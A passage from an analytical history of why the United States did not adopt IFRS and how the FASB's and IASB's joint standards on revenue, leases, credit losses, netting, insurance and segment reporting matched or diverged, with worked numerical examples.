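The SEC's staff published their final report on 13 July 2012, the chief accountant's last day in the job. Cahill's *SEC Staff Publishes Final Report on Work Plan Regarding Incorporating IFRS* (2012) pointed out that the report did not recommend whether, how or when to use IFRS. An introductory note to the SEC's *Work Plan for the Consideration of Incorporating International Financial Reporting Standards* (2012) explained that more analysis was needed on the "threshold policy question" of whether moving to IFRS would be good for American markets and investors. After more than two years of work, the SEC had a detailed account of the difficulties but had not answered that question.

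An SEC spokesman said a staff recommendation was the logical next step but had no timetable, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Still in flux* (2012). With a presidential election due in November, observers expected no decision before 2013. Hans Hoogervorst, who had succeeded Tweedie as IASB chairman, said that "the era of convergence is coming to an end" and urged the Americans to join while the board was setting a new agenda.

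Deloitte's *SEC staff report on IFRS* (2012) collected other reactions. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, asked the SEC to let companies choose IFRS. Financial Executives International, which represents finance directors, said the SEC should not feel compelled to act until it had studied the matter enough. The CFA Institute warned, correctly, that failing to act was "in substance, a decision not to incorporate IFRS".

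Other countries were also waiting. Robert Herz, a former chairman of the FASB, said in August 2011 that Japan was looking to the American decision, according to West (2011), *Response to Request for Comment*, a submission to the SEC. Japan let its companies use IFRS, but after that year's natural disasters it had postponed a decision on requiring it. A large country can make a common standard more attractive to others by adopting it, and less attractive by hesitating.

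### The obstacles and the foundation's reply

The IFRS Foundation's staff answered the report in October 2012. They had a stake in American adoption but could also draw on the experience of more than 100 countries that had already switched.

#### References to US GAAP in laws and contracts

American statutes, regulations and private contracts refer to US GAAP by name. A loan agreement, for example, may limit a company's debt to three times its profit under US GAAP. If the SEC required IFRS, the borrower would have to renegotiate the loan or keep a second set of figures. The Journal of Accountancy reported that a direct switch might also need new federal and state legislation. Writing the content of IFRS into US GAAP would leave the references in place, which was one reason industry regulators preferred that method.

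The IFRS Foundation's staff replied that many countries had kept such references and specified that IFRS counted as equivalent to national rules. This solves the wording problem, but neither this approach nor the American plan to keep the name "US GAAP" would help a borrower that breaks its debt limit because its profit is lower under the new standard.

#### The cost of conversion

To convert to IFRS, a company might have to change its accounting systems, controls and procedures and train its staff. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the SEC's staff found that most companies' employees knew little or nothing about IFRS. Small companies without foreign operations were more worried than multinationals, because they would have to pay for the change but had few foreign competitors that investors might want to compare them with.

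The IFRS Foundation's staff offered figures from elsewhere:

| Place | Companies | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 146 surveyed | 66% budgeted less than C$500,000 |
| South Korea | Non-financial | US$250,000 |
| South Korea | Financial | US$2.4 million |
| Brazil | Survey | 77% spent less than US$1 million |
| Europe | Smaller companies | 0.31% of turnover, then 0.06% for recurring costs |

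The SEC's $32 million figure is far larger than these sums, but it was for some of the world's largest companies. As a share of revenue, the European figure for smaller companies is about two and a half times the SEC's 0.125%. The foundation's own evidence therefore supports the complaint that the burden would fall most heavily on small companies.

The foundation's staff had a better argument about which costs to attribute to adopting IFRS. A decade of convergence had already narrowed the differences between the two sets of standards, and companies would have to pay to implement the boards' new joint standards whether or not the United States adopted IFRS. The foundation's staff also objected that the SEC's staff had not analysed the benefits of adoption. But they conceded that in the short term the benefits might be smaller for the United States, which already had respected standards, than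 for countries whose rules only local investors understood.

#### Control over the standards

Minke-Girard said that the vast majority of participants in American markets opposed making the IASB's standards directly binding. They were more sympathetic to endorsement, which would let the United States keep some influence over the rules. The SEC's staff thought the FASB could accept the "vast majority" of IASB standards unchanged but should be able to alter a standard or fill a gap.

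The two sides were close on endorsement. The IFRS Foundation's staff called it a "sovereignty circuit-breaker" and said that most IFRS countries used it. They asked only that refusals be rare, because each exception makes accounts harder to compare and gives other countries an excuse to make their own exceptions. Three of the IASB's 15 members were then American, and the staff suggested that US views would carry more weight if the country committed to IFRS.

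Exceptions were already common, at least formally. West cited a study by the accounting firm PwC showing that most countries requiring IFRS had adopted a local version, and an analyst's estimate that less than 16% of the world's markets used the IASB's text unaltered. West, who was asking for an American exception, had reason to stress these numbers. Even a small departure, such as the EU's carve-out on hedge accounting, counts as a local version in these figures.

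#### Voluntary funding

The staff's greatest worry about funding was the IFRS Foundation's reliance on voluntary contributions from the large accounting firms. Journal of Accountancy reported that seven firms were expected to provide about 25% of the foundation's funding in 2012. These firms audit accounts prepared under the standards and advise clients on them, so investors might suspect that the firms' contributions bought influence. The staff also found that contributions came from fewer than 30 countries, although more than 100 used IFRS in some form.

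The American shortfall made this reliance worse. The IFRS Foundation expected US sources to supply about 8% of the money it received from countries in 2012, while the US share based on GDP would have been 20%. The SEC said that it could not raise money for a private organisation and might need Congress to approve any direct payment. One proposed condition for a seat on the Monitoring Board was a financial contribution from the member's jurisdiction, so the SEC's seat could depend on donations that it was not allowed to solicit.

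The foundation's staff disputed the count of countries and arrived at 69 by including each of the EU's 27 member states and the countries that paid royalties for using the standards. That count is generous, because buying a licence is different from supporting the organisation. Their figures on the decline in voluntary funding are more persuasive. It had fallen from 43% of income in 2007 to 33% in 2011, and a public scheme in the United States would have reduced it to 27% of country contributions. The staff also noted that the US Federal Reserve already contributed, which suggests that public funding from the United States was possible.

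The two staffs also disagreed about the FASB's work. The SEC staff counted the time FASB employees spent on joint projects as an American contribution in kind. The foundation's staff replied that both boards had shared the effort and the benefits.

#### Missing industry guidance

US GAAP has special rules for many industries, while the IASB prefers standards that apply across industries. The SEC's staff found IFRS underdeveloped for insurers, mining and oil companies, and companies whose prices are set by a public authority.

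If an electricity company spends $50 million on storm repairs, its regulator may let it recover the money by raising prices over the next five years. US GAAP allows the company to record the right to those higher prices as an asset, which offsets the cost. IFRS had no equivalent standard at the time, so the company might have had to report the full loss at once and higher profits later. American regulators told the SEC's staff that losing such rules would impair their supervision and give investors less useful information.

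The IFRS Foundation's staff admitted that there were gaps and said that the IASB would fill them over time. Until then, IFRS often let companies follow domestic rules on subjects it didn't cover, as Australian insurers did. The staff also pointed out that an advisory committee had told the SEC in 2008 to remove industry guidance from US GAAP because it made the rules needlessly complex. Whether IFRS needed more industry guidance was therefore partly a matter of opinion. But electricity companies still faced a real gap, and a promise of future guidance gave the SEC little reason to adopt IFRS before that guidance existed.

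#### Uneven application abroad

A common standard makes accounts comparable only if companies in different countries apply it in the same way. In November 2011, the SEC's staff published a study of the accounts of 183 companies that used IFRS (SEC, 2011). They found that the accounts generally complied with the standards but that practice varied. They cautioned that they had not compared these accounts with American ones and might have found similar problems there. The study therefore shows a limit to what a single standard can achieve, but it does not show that US GAAP does better.

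The SEC's staff also wanted the IFRS Interpretations Committee, which answers questions about unclear standards, to work faster. The IFRS Foundation's staff agreed and said the Foundation had already made reforms. On enforcement, they replied that the IASB had no power over national regulators or auditors. American adoption would leave the SEC in full charge of enforcement at home and might give it influence over enforcement elsewhere. Their strongest point was that countries cannot apply accounting rules consistently with one another while they use different rules.

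### How a ban on an inventory method threatened a tax bill

Suppose a shop buys one unit of a product for $10 and later an identical one for $14, then sells one of them for $20. The shop's profit depends on which unit it assumes it sold. Under last-in-first-out (LIFO), it subtracts the newest cost, $14, from the sale price, while under first-in-first-out (FIFO) it subtracts the oldest, $10.

| $ | LIFO | FIFO |
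|---|---|---|
| Sale | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of the unit sold | 14 | 10 |
| Profit | 6 | 10 |
| Value of the unit left in stock | 10 | 14 |
| Tax on the profit at 35% | 2.10 | 3.50 |

Before tax, the shop's cash flow is the same in both columns. At the 35% federal rate of those years, LIFO lowers the shop's tax by $1.40. The shop can defer this tax for decades if prices keep rising and it keeps replacing its stock.

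US GAAP allows both methods, but IFRS bans LIFO. In most cases, a difference like this would not affect a company's taxes, because American companies often use different figures for their tax returns and their published accounts. Inventory is an exception because section 472(c) of the Internal Revenue Code requires a company that uses LIFO for tax to use it when reporting profit to shareholders and lenders too. CFO, a publication for finance executives, described a company that gave its bank a table showing its results under both IFRS and US GAAP. The IRS ruled that the company had violated section 472(c).

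An American company forced to publish IFRS accounts would therefore have to stop using LIFO in them and could lose the right to use it for tax. It would then pay more tax on future sales when prices rose, and it would also owe the tax that LIFO had let it put off. If the shop made its sale in an earlier year, it has a "LIFO reserve" of $4, the difference between the two values of its remaining stock. When it leaves LIFO, it must add that $4 to its taxable income, usually over four years, and pay the $1.40 of tax it had put off. The reserve is not cash, so the shop has to find the money elsewhere.

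Jade West made this case in an August 2011 letter to the SEC for the LIFO Coalition, a group of more than 120 companies and trade associations. West warned that some companies' reserves exceeded their net worth and that the tax bill would bankrupt many of them. The letter cited an official estimate that abolishing LIFO for tax would raise about $70 billion over ten years, most of which the coalition attributed to past reserves. But that estimate covered all companies, and the SEC regulates only those that issue securities to the public, so requiring IFRS would have cost less.

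Congress could have spared companies the tax bill by removing the link between tax and published accounts, as The Tax Adviser noted. The coalition believed the Treasury could excuse companies from it without new legislation, but could get no assurance that the Treasury would. West therefore asked the SEC to let companies keep LIFO even if it adopted the rest of IFRS. But the 2011 plan aimed to let US companies claim full compliance with the IASB's text, and companies that kept LIFO could not have done so.

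The IFRS Foundation's staff treated LIFO as a tax problem for the Treasury to solve. They also said the coalition avoided defending LIFO as a way of reporting to investors. But West's letter did defend it, arguing that LIFO is usually sounder when costs are rising because it compares current prices with current costs. The foundation was right on the larger point, since the danger came from American tax law, but the SEC did not control the Treasury or Congress. The switching cost *C* included costs created by other laws, which an accounting regulator could not remove on its own.

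### Why the SEC did not decide

The best-known economic analysis from the time is *Global Accounting Convergence and the Potential Adoption of IFRS by the U.S.* (2010), by Luzi Hail, Christian Leuz and Peter Wysocki. They expected American adoption to bring investors lasting but modest gains in comparability. Multinationals would get most of the savings from using one set of rules, while all companies would pay the one-time cost of conversion. They doubted that adoption would do much to improve the quality of American accounts, which also depends on enforcement and managers' incentives.

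Much of the record fits this account. Small companies objected more than large ones, the SEC had noted that foreign investors already understood US GAAP, and the IFRS Foundation conceded that the early benefits might be small. The 2007 rule had also settled the main foreign complaint, so the SEC could postpone a decision with little harm. But the SEC never concluded that the costs exceeded the benefits. Its only detailed estimate covered 110 large companies, and its staff never tried to add up the benefits.

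The desire for national control explains why direct adoption had so little support. It explains the whole outcome less convincingly, because the 2011 plan would have kept the FASB and let it change the IASB's standards. Most IFRS countries had accepted similar terms. Still, Americans may have suspected that a board expected to approve nearly everything would have little power. The funding dispute also suggests political reluctance, since nobody in Washington found a way to cover a shortfall of about £3 million a year, a trivial sum for the federal government.

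The effect of the financial crisis is harder to assess because it made adoption less likely in some ways and more likely in others. It gave the SEC more urgent work, including dozens of rules required by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the IASB's hurried change of October 2008 gave sceptics an example of political interference. But the crisis also led the G20 to call for a single standard, and the SEC repeated its support for one in 2010, after the worst had passed. The SEC's more urgent work can explain a delay of a few years, but it can't easily explain why the SEC still had not adopted IFRS long after markets had recovered.

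Schapiro's arrival probably slowed the process. Before taking office, she had distanced herself from the timetable Cox proposed. But she was chair when the commission endorsed the goal in 2010 and when the staff produced their plan for reaching it, and none of her successors has required IFRS. A different chair might have held the vote in 2011, but it is unclear whether a majority would have voted for IFRS.

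The best-supported explanation is that adoption offered modest benefits at high, unevenly spread costs, and that concern about control ruled out its simplest form. The record doesn't show how much each factor mattered. The crisis and the change of chair came within months of each other, so their effects on the timetable are hard to separate. The 2011 plan was designed to reduce both the cost of switching and the loss of control. A reasoned rejection of it might have shown which mattered more, but the commissioners never voted and so never had to give their reasons.

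The United States did not adopt IFRS despite strong pressure to do so. By the time the roadmap appeared, 113 countries required or allowed IFRS, the G20 had called for a single standard, and the SEC's commissioners had voted unanimously to propose a date. The first prediction of the lock-in claim, that strong pressure brings large jurisdictions to one standard, therefore failed in the world's largest capital market.

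## 2006 to 2016: the joint standards that matched and those that split

While the SEC considered whether to adopt IFRS, the FASB and IASB worked through the joint projects in their 2006 memorandum. Their revenue rules were almost identical. Their lease rules matched on the balance sheet but differed on how to report the expense, and their credit loss rules differed even though the G20 had asked for a single approach. The same two boards ran all these projects in much the same way, so comparing them helps to show when large jurisdictions can agree.

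### How two boards wrote one standard

The boards' staffs wrote joint papers and their members discussed them at joint meetings, but the boards always voted separately. Each published its own draft for comment, even where the wording was the same, and put the final rules in its own rulebook. The revenue standard, for example, is IFRS 15 in the IASB's rulebook and Topic 606 in the FASB's. If a majority on either board changed its mind, the other board could follow, try to persuade it to reconsider, or carry on alone.

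The boards also had different constituents. The FASB's comment letters came mostly from American companies, banks, auditors and investors, and its rules had to satisfy the SEC. The IASB needed standards that more than 100 jurisdictions could use and that the EU would endorse. A compromise that both boards liked could still fail if either board's constituents objected.

The joint standards took a long time to develop. On leases alone, the boards consulted the public three times, received more than 1,700 comment letters and held 15 public round tables, according to the IASB's *IFRS 16 Leases Effects Analysis* (2016).

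By 2011 the boards had closely aligned their standards on business combinations (how a company accounts for buying another) and measuring fair value. The CFA Institute (2024) also counts segment reporting and consolidation as convergence successes.

### Revenue: a common model that mostly held

Revenue is the top line of the income statement, and the hard part is deciding when a company has earned it. In May 2014 the boards issued a common model with five steps:

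1. Identify the contract with the customer.
2. Identify the separate goods or services the company has promised.
3. Work out the total price.
4. Divide the price among the promises.
5. Record revenue as the company fulfils each promise.

Suppose a telephone company sells a handset and two years of service together for $1,600. Sold separately, the handset would cost $500 and the service $1,500. Under both IFRS and US GAAP, the company divides the $1,600 in proportion to those prices. It records $400 in revenue when it hands over the phone and $1,200 over the next 24 months, or $50 a month.

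In an appendix to its standard, the IASB wrote that the boards had reached "the same conclusions on all requirements", apart from some minor differences. One of these concerns customers who may not pay. A seller can use the model only if it will "probably" collect its money. Both standards use that word, but in IFRS it means a chance above 50%, while Boissou and Kumah's *Revenue accounting* (2026) puts the usual American reading at 75% to 80% or higher. A seller that puts its chance of payment at 65% can use the model under IFRS, but under US GAAP it may have to treat any cash it receives as a liability for the time being.

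#### Why the boards could agree

Both boards wanted to replace their revenue standards because the industry-specific rules in US GAAP could produce different results for similar sales, and the general standards in IFRS gave little help with complicated contracts. Deloitte's *Revenue Recognition* describes the aim as streamlining the requirements and providing "a more robust framework for addressing revenue issues".

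A new model therefore didn't require either side to accept the other's rule. The companies with the most to complain about were also similar in both places. European and American telephone companies both objected to the cost of splitting the price of millions of contracts, so their complaints gave the boards no reason to adopt different rules.

#### What later amendments changed

After issuing the standard, the boards set up a joint group to discuss problems companies had in applying it. The group resolved most of them without changing the text, according to IAS Plus' *IASB publishes clarifications to IFRS 15* (2016). For the rest, the IASB published amendments on 12 April 2016, and the FASB followed within a month with "slightly different" ones, as Mazars' *Beyond the GAAP No. 99* (2016) reported. The IASB then planned no more changes until a later review. The group's American members kept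 meeting, with the IASB as an observer.

Some of the resulting differences can move revenue from one year to another. Suppose a customer agrees in November to pay $1 million to renew a software licence from 1 January. Under US GAAP, the seller must wait until January to record the revenue. IFRS has no such rule, and Boissou and Kumah of KPMG think a company may choose to record it in November if it does so consistently. For shipping costs and sales taxes, the FASB also let companies choose simpler treatments that IFRS does not offer.

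In 2021 the FASB made a larger change, which affects companies that buy other companies. Suppose a software firm has taken $100 from customers for support it has not yet provided. The work will cost $60, and a reasonable profit on it would be $10. Under IFRS, a buyer of the firm records this obligation at its fair value of about $70 and later reports only $70 of revenue. The FASB's amendment makes an American buyer carry over the full $100. This required an exception to the FASB's rules on business combinations, another subject on which the boards had agreed.

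These amendments are evidence against the second prediction of the lock-in claim, that shared rules stay shared. The FASB came to prefer something else on several details and changed its own text without the IASB. But neither board has abandoned the five steps, and Boissou and Kumah still called the two standards "substantially converged" in September 2026. Sharing a standard may so far have discouraged larger changes.

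### Leases: the same liability, a different expense

Under the old rules, both IFRS and US GAAP put a lease on the balance sheet only if it resembled a purchase, and treated other leases, called operating leases, as ordinary rent. An airline that rented an aircraft often showed neither the aircraft nor a debt on its balance sheet, though it would have shown both if it had borrowed money to buy the same aircraft. According to the IASB, listed companies using either set of rules left almost $3 trillion of disclosed lease commitments off their balance sheets.

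The lease standards that both boards issued in early 2016 require a company to record a liability for the rent it has promised to pay and an asset for its right to use the leased property. Both standards exempt leases of 12 months or less, and IFRS also exempts leases of cheap items such as personal computers.

Take a three-year lease with a payment of $100 at the end of each year and an interest rate of 5%. The opening liability is the present value of the payments:

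100 ÷ 1.05 + 100 ÷ 1.05² + 100 ÷ 1.05³ = 95.2 + 90.7 + 86.4 ≈ $272

This figure is the same under both standards. Under IFRS, the company then treats the lease like a purchase on credit. It writes off the asset in three equal parts of about $90.8 and adds interest, which falls each year as the debt shrinks. Under US GAAP, if this is an operating lease, the company reports a single expense that is the same each year.

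| $ | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability at start of year | 272.3 | 185.9 | 95.2 | |
| IFRS: write-off of asset | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 272.3 |
| IFRS: interest | 13.6 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 27.7 |
| IFRS: total expense | 104.4 | 100.1 | 95.5 | 300.0 |
| US operating lease: total expense | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 300.0 |

For a company with many leases, the difference in total expense can disappear. If it starts one such lease every year, it will soon have one lease in its first year, one in its second and one in its third, and its yearly expense will be $300 under either standard. For this reason, the IASB predicted that the front-loading would be insignificant for many companies.

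The difference in presentation does not cancel out in this way. IFRS counts the interest as a finance cost, while US GAAP counts the whole $300 as an operating cost, so operating profit is about $28 higher under IFRS. EBITDA, which measures profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, is $300 higher under IFRS because it excludes the entire lease cost, while under US GAAP it deducts all of it. This matters because lenders often base debt limits on EBITDA.

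#### Why they agreed on one half only

The boards had nearly matched on the expense too. Their joint draft of May 2013 offered companies two patterns of expense, partly to address objections to front-loading, according to Grant Thornton's *IFRS News Special Edition on Leases*. The IASB then returned to a single pattern for all leases, while the FASB kept two.

There is a reasonable case for each choice. Both boards had decided that every lease creates a debt, so it is consistent to report interest on every lease. A company using IFRS also doesn't have to sort its leases into two kinds, and can track them with the systems it already uses for equipment it owns. But a tenant who pays the same rent every year may find it odd to report a falling expense. The American model also left most companies' income and cash flow statements unchanged, and some companies told the IASB that they expected it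 to be cheaper to introduce.

The old lease standards were very similar, so different traditions cannot explain this split. Both had allowed a level expense for operating leases, which the FASB kept and the IASB dropped.

### Credit losses: a split in spite of the G20

A bank that lends to thousands of people knows that some will not repay. It records an "allowance" for those losses, which reduces its profit and the value of its loans. Before the financial crisis, IFRS and US GAAP both let a bank record an allowance only after something had gone wrong, such as a missed payment. The IFRS text of 2003 excluded losses from future events "no matter how likely".

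The IASB had adopted that strict wording partly to match US GAAP and partly to stop banks manipulating their profits, according to a history by Kees Camfferman cited in *Reflections on the development of the FASB's and IASB's expected-loss methods* (Hashim, Li and O'Hanlon, 2018). Convergence had therefore helped to spread a rule that many people later blamed for delaying the recognition of losses before the crisis.

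In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20, urged the two boards to agree on a common standard that would have banks recognise loan losses earlier. The boards accepted that banks should use forecasts as well as past events to estimate losses, but they could not agree on how much of the expected loss a bank should record on the day it makes a loan.

#### Two ideas about a new loan

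Suppose a bank makes a five-year loan of $1,000,000. It thinks there is a 5% chance that the borrower will default at some point, in which case the bank would lose 40% of the money. Its expected loss is $1,000,000 × 5% × 40%, or $20,000.

Banks charge risky borrowers more interest, and part of that interest covers the expected loss. The IASB's first proposal, in November 2009, would therefore have required a bank to spread the expected loss over the life of the loan by reporting less interest income, about $4,000 less a year in the example, ignoring discounting. Many people thought this best described how lending works, but banks said it would be very hard to apply because they kept interest and credit-risk data in different systems.

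Under the FASB's proposal of May 2010, a bank would have recorded the full $20,000 as a loss at once. The board's members worried that allowances had been "too little, too late", and were smallest just before a downturn, when banks needed them most. Critics replied that a bank that has just lent $1,000,000 on fair terms has not lost $20,000. Under the proposal, they argued, it would report a loss on the first day and then extra profit as it collected the interest meant to cover that loss.

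#### How the compromise failed

In January 2011 the boards published a joint proposal that divided loans into a "good book" and a "bad book". By that summer they had turned it into a model with three buckets. New loans would go into the first bucket, with an allowance for losses over at least the next 12 months. Loans that got worse would move to the other two, with an allowance for losses over their remaining life. In July 2012 the boards finished discussing all joint questions about the model's general framework.

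The FASB began work on a different model the next month. Its American constituents had "bombarded" it with questions, mostly about the use of two different measurements in one allowance, according to the Journal of Accountancy. *Expected-Loss-Based Accounting for the Impairment of Financial Instruments* (O'Hanlon, Hashim and Li, 2015) lists the board's objections. The board thought the test for moving a loan out of the first bucket seemed much the same as the old rule, since a bank would again wait for something to go wrong. It also objected that banks could manage their profits by choosing when to move loans, and that an allowance could jump suddenly when a loan left the first bucket.

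In February 2013 the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors asked for a single set of standards on financial instruments by the end of the year. That December the FASB voted to continue with its own model. It also dropped a test for deciding which loans a bank may carry at cost, which it had aligned with the IASB's test. The FASB's chairman said the two tests would have given similar results, but "the cost would be great" (*Financial instruments convergence in doubt after FASB decisions*, Journal of Accountancy, 2013).

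#### The two models at work

The IASB issued its final rules in 2014 as part of IFRS 9. A loan passes through up to three stages:

- **Stage 1** covers new loans and those whose credit risk has not risen significantly. The allowance covers losses from defaults that could happen in the next 12 months.
- **Stage 2** covers loans whose risk has risen significantly. The allowance covers defaults over the whole remaining life.
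- **Stage 3** covers loans that have already gone bad. The allowance still covers the whole life, and the bank now calculates interest only on the amount it expects to recover.

The FASB's 2016 standard uses the current expected credit loss (CECL) model, which has no stages. From the first day of every loan, a bank records the losses it expects over the loan's life.

Suppose the borrower in the example has a 1% chance of defaulting in the first year, and that a year later its business is in trouble and the chance of default over the remaining life has risen to 15%. Without discounting, the allowances are:

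| | IFRS | US GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Opening calculation | $1,000,000 × 1% × 40% | $1,000,000 × 5% × 40% |
| Opening allowance | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Allowance after the borrower's trouble | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Extra charge at that point | $56,000 | $40,000 |

The American bank starts with five times the allowance. The IFRS bank catches up later with a larger charge, the jump that the FASB disliked. The two models can produce the same allowance once a loan has clearly deteriorated, so they differ mainly on healthy loans.

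Healthy loans are most of what a bank owns. In a sample of 84 European banks, O'Hanlon and colleagues found that loans without repayment problems were worth about seven times the banks' equity. If each of these loans had the example's opening gap of 1.6% of the loan, the total would be about 11% of equity before tax. The real figure would be lower for a bank with many older loans, which have less time left to default, but the choice of model clearly mattered.

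#### Why American and European banks wanted different answers

Before the crisis the two sets of rules were similar on paper, but American banks applied theirs more cautiously. Hashim and colleagues heard this in confidential conversations with senior people who had followed the project, and a letter from the American Bankers Association supports it. American banks normally treated a borrower losing a job as the event that caused a loss, while the events listed in IFRS, such as a missed payment, usually came later.

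American bank supervisors had encouraged this caution. In 1998 the SEC made SunTrust, a large bank, cut its allowance by $100 million because it suspected that banks were saving up profits for bad years. The supervisors objected that pressure to reduce allowances could make banks less safe. Supervisors generally worry more about allowances that are too small than about ones that are too large, because a failed bank does far more damage than an overcautious one. After the crisis they had a strong argument against a 12-month allowance, because it could have left some American banks with less than they already held, even though the reform was meant to increase allowances.

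European banks started with lower allowances, so moving to lifetime losses on every loan would have cost them more. They also tended to agree with the IASB that interest already compensates for expected losses. In 2011 the British bank Barclays complained that even the joint proposal's minimum allowance for healthy loans served bank supervision rather than financial reporting.

Supervisors outside the United States also had less need to rely on the accounts. Many large European banks used their own risk models to calculate capital, the cushion that supervisors require against losses. If these banks' allowances were lower than the expected losses calculated by their models, international capital rules made them deduct the difference from their capital. American supervisors could in principle adopt similar corrections, but Hashim and colleagues cite a 2013 study that found them unwilling to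 override US GAAP in this area.

The dispute was more complicated than a contest between American and European supervisors. The Basel Committee, which includes both, had asked in 2009 for allowances that reflected expected losses "over the life of the portfolio", which is closer to the FASB's model. American banks did not all want that model either. Some financial institutions worried about its effect on their capital, and in 2013 fifteen of the largest US banks urged the two boards to settle their differences. Investors were the FASB's firmest supporters.

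Investors also disagreed about which board's method for credit losses was better. In a CFA Institute survey of more than 300 members, reported in FM magazine's *Survey shows division over FASB, IASB credit loss proposals* (2013), 92% wanted the two boards to use the same method. But respondents in the Americas preferred the FASB's by 53% to 41%, while those in Europe, the Middle East and Africa preferred the IASB's by 50% to 40%.

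### Derivative netting and insurance

Suppose a bank is owed $100 on one derivative contract and owes $90 on another with the same counterparty, and the two sides have agreed to offset the amounts if either defaults. US GAAP lets the bank show a single asset of $10. IFRS usually requires it to show an asset of $100 and a liability of $90, because the right to offset applies only after a default.

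In January 2011 the boards proposed a common rule close to the international one. It would have made the balance sheets of large American derivatives dealers look far bigger, and American limits on bank borrowing used those figures. The FASB kept its exception. The boards agreed instead that companies should disclose both the gross and the net amounts in their notes, so investors can convert one presentation into the other.

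The boards worked together on insurance for several years, but the IASB needed a new standard much more than the FASB did. US GAAP had long-established rules for insurers, while IFRS had only a temporary standard that left most national practices in place. In February 2014 the FASB decided to make limited improvements to its existing rules, and the IASB finished its standard, IFRS 17, alone in 2017. Boissou and Kumah explain that the two also differ in scope, because IFRS 17 applies to insurance contracts whoever issues them, while the American rules apply to contracts issued by insurance companies.

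### What separated the successes from the failures

Observers have offered several explanations for why some projects succeeded and others did not. Five projects are too few to isolate any one cause, but some explanations fit the record better than others.

| Project | Old rules | Effect on bank capital | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Very different | Little | Matched, with small differences |
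| Leases | Similar | Little | Liability matched, expense split |
| Credit losses | Similar on paper, stricter practice in the US | Large | Split |
| Derivative netting | Different | Large in the US | Split, with shared disclosures |
| Insurance | Detailed in US GAAP, temporary in IFRS | Little | Split |

**Prior domestic practice** matters, but the distance between the old rules is a poor guide to whether the new ones matched. The boards agreed on revenue although their old rules were far apart, and split on lease expense although their old lease rules were already similar. Whether both boards were ready to give up their existing rules seems to matter more. Both wanted new revenue rules and both wanted leases on the balance sheet. The FASB, however, was content with a level lease expense, with netting and with most of its insurance rules, and US banks were used to larger allowances. In the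 lock-in model, *D* is the value a jurisdiction places on its own rule, and it was high in every case that split.

This explanation could be circular if the only evidence that a board liked its old rule was that it kept the rule. There is separate evidence for credit losses, where American allowances were higher than those under IFRS before the crisis, and for insurance, where the old IFRS standard was temporary. There is much less such evidence for leases.

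**Organised opposition** was present almost everywhere, including in the projects that succeeded. Telephone companies opposed the revenue standard but did not stop it, and the lease project put some $3 trillion of commitments on balance sheets, although many companies had preferred to keep them off. Opposition divided the boards only where it was stronger on one side of the Atlantic, as with credit losses and netting. Opponents concentrated in one jurisdiction need to persuade only their own board to withdraw, whereas a group that loses equally everywhere has to persuade both boards to drop the proposal.

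**Links to bank regulation** made the credit-loss and netting projects harder, because a change in the accounts could change how much a bank was allowed to lend. But the boards also split on insurance and lease expense, which hardly affected bank capital, and they agreed on how to measure fair value, which mattered greatly to banks. Regulation probably increased the importance of disagreements that had other causes.

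Exhaustion is most plausible as an explanation for the later failures. The FASB dropped the shared test for loans in December 2013 and the joint insurance project in February 2014, and the boards parted on lease expense in March 2014. These three splits came within four months, after more than a decade of joint work. But exhaustion does not easily explain the 2011 split over netting, and the boards still issued the revenue standard in May 2014.

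The fading prospect of American companies adopting IFRS may also explain the cluster. In July 2012 the SEC's staff published their final report without recommending IFRS, and a month later the FASB began to leave the joint credit-loss model. Once American companies were unlikely to switch to IFRS, the FASB had less to gain from matching it, and each later compromise would have been harder to justify to the companies that had to pay for it. No document shows that the report influenced the board's decision to leave the joint model, and complaints from its own constituents are enough to explain that decision.

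## 2014 to 2026: two systems side by side

Nobody announced the end of convergence. The SEC never withdrew its 2010 statement supporting a single set of global standards, and the IFRS Foundation's *Jurisdictional Profile* (2025) for the United States still cites it as the country's public commitment. The profile also records that the SEC has no plans to let American listed companies use IFRS. However, the SEC never formally chose to keep US GAAP either. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capital Markets and International Accounting Standards* found that the SEC had given no clear sign of whether the country should keep its own rules, adopt IFRS or converge with them.

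In practice, what a company may use depends on where it comes from and whether it has listed its shares:

| Company | Rules it may use in the United States |
|---|---|
| American, listed | US GAAP only |
| Foreign private issuer | US GAAP, or the IASB's own IFRS without reconciliation, or home-country rules with reconciliation |
| American, unlisted | Its own choice, subject to what its owners and lenders want |

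An unlisted American subsidiary of a German group can therefore keep its books under IFRS, while a listed American competitor cannot.

The FASB and IASB still talk to each other. The FASB belongs to the Accounting Standards Advisory Forum, a group of national standard-setters that advises the IASB, and the two boards hold joint education sessions on their work plans. Each board can learn what the other plans to do, but neither has to follow the other.

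### Segment reporting: a shared rule that one board changed

According to the CFA Institute (2024), the two boards began setting separate agendas when they split over credit losses. Some of the subjects they then chose were ones where their rules already matched. Andreas Barckow, then the IASB's chair, conceded that "keeping converged literature converged is oftentimes easier said than done".

Segment reporting is the clearest case. A carmaker that also lends to its customers runs two businesses, and investors want to know how each is doing. Both sets of rules require a company to report separately on the parts of its business that its top managers review separately. The IASB took this approach from the United States in 2006, when it replaced its own standard with one close to the American text.

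In 2023 the FASB added to its version. American companies must now disclose the significant expenses of each segment, and must give some segment figures in their interim reports as well as once a year. The change first applied to annual reports for 2024. Suppose the car-making segment has revenue of $500 million:

| $ million | US GAAP from 2024 | IFRS |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 500 | 500 |
| Materials | 280 | |
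| Wages | 90 | |
| Other costs | 50 | |
| Segment profit | 80 | 80 |

A company using IFRS may have to disclose a few specified items, such as depreciation, but not the full list. In August 2024 the CFA Institute noted that the IASB had not issued a similar standard or begun work on one.

The FASB wanted something different and changed a rule that the boards had shared for 17 years, so the strong form of the second lock-in prediction, that shared rules stay shared, fails here. But the FASB gave up very little by acting alone, because it added a requirement to the common rule instead of replacing it. It didn't change how a company identifies its segments, and investors can still compare segment revenue and profit across the two systems.

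### Shared rules that held

The shared definition of fair value has lasted better. In May 2011 the boards issued matching rules that define fair value as the price a company would receive for selling an asset, or pay to transfer a liability, in an orderly transaction between market participants. Both rulebooks give priority to quoted prices, then other market data, then the company's own estimates. If a share trades at $50, a bank holding it at fair value records it at $50 under either system.

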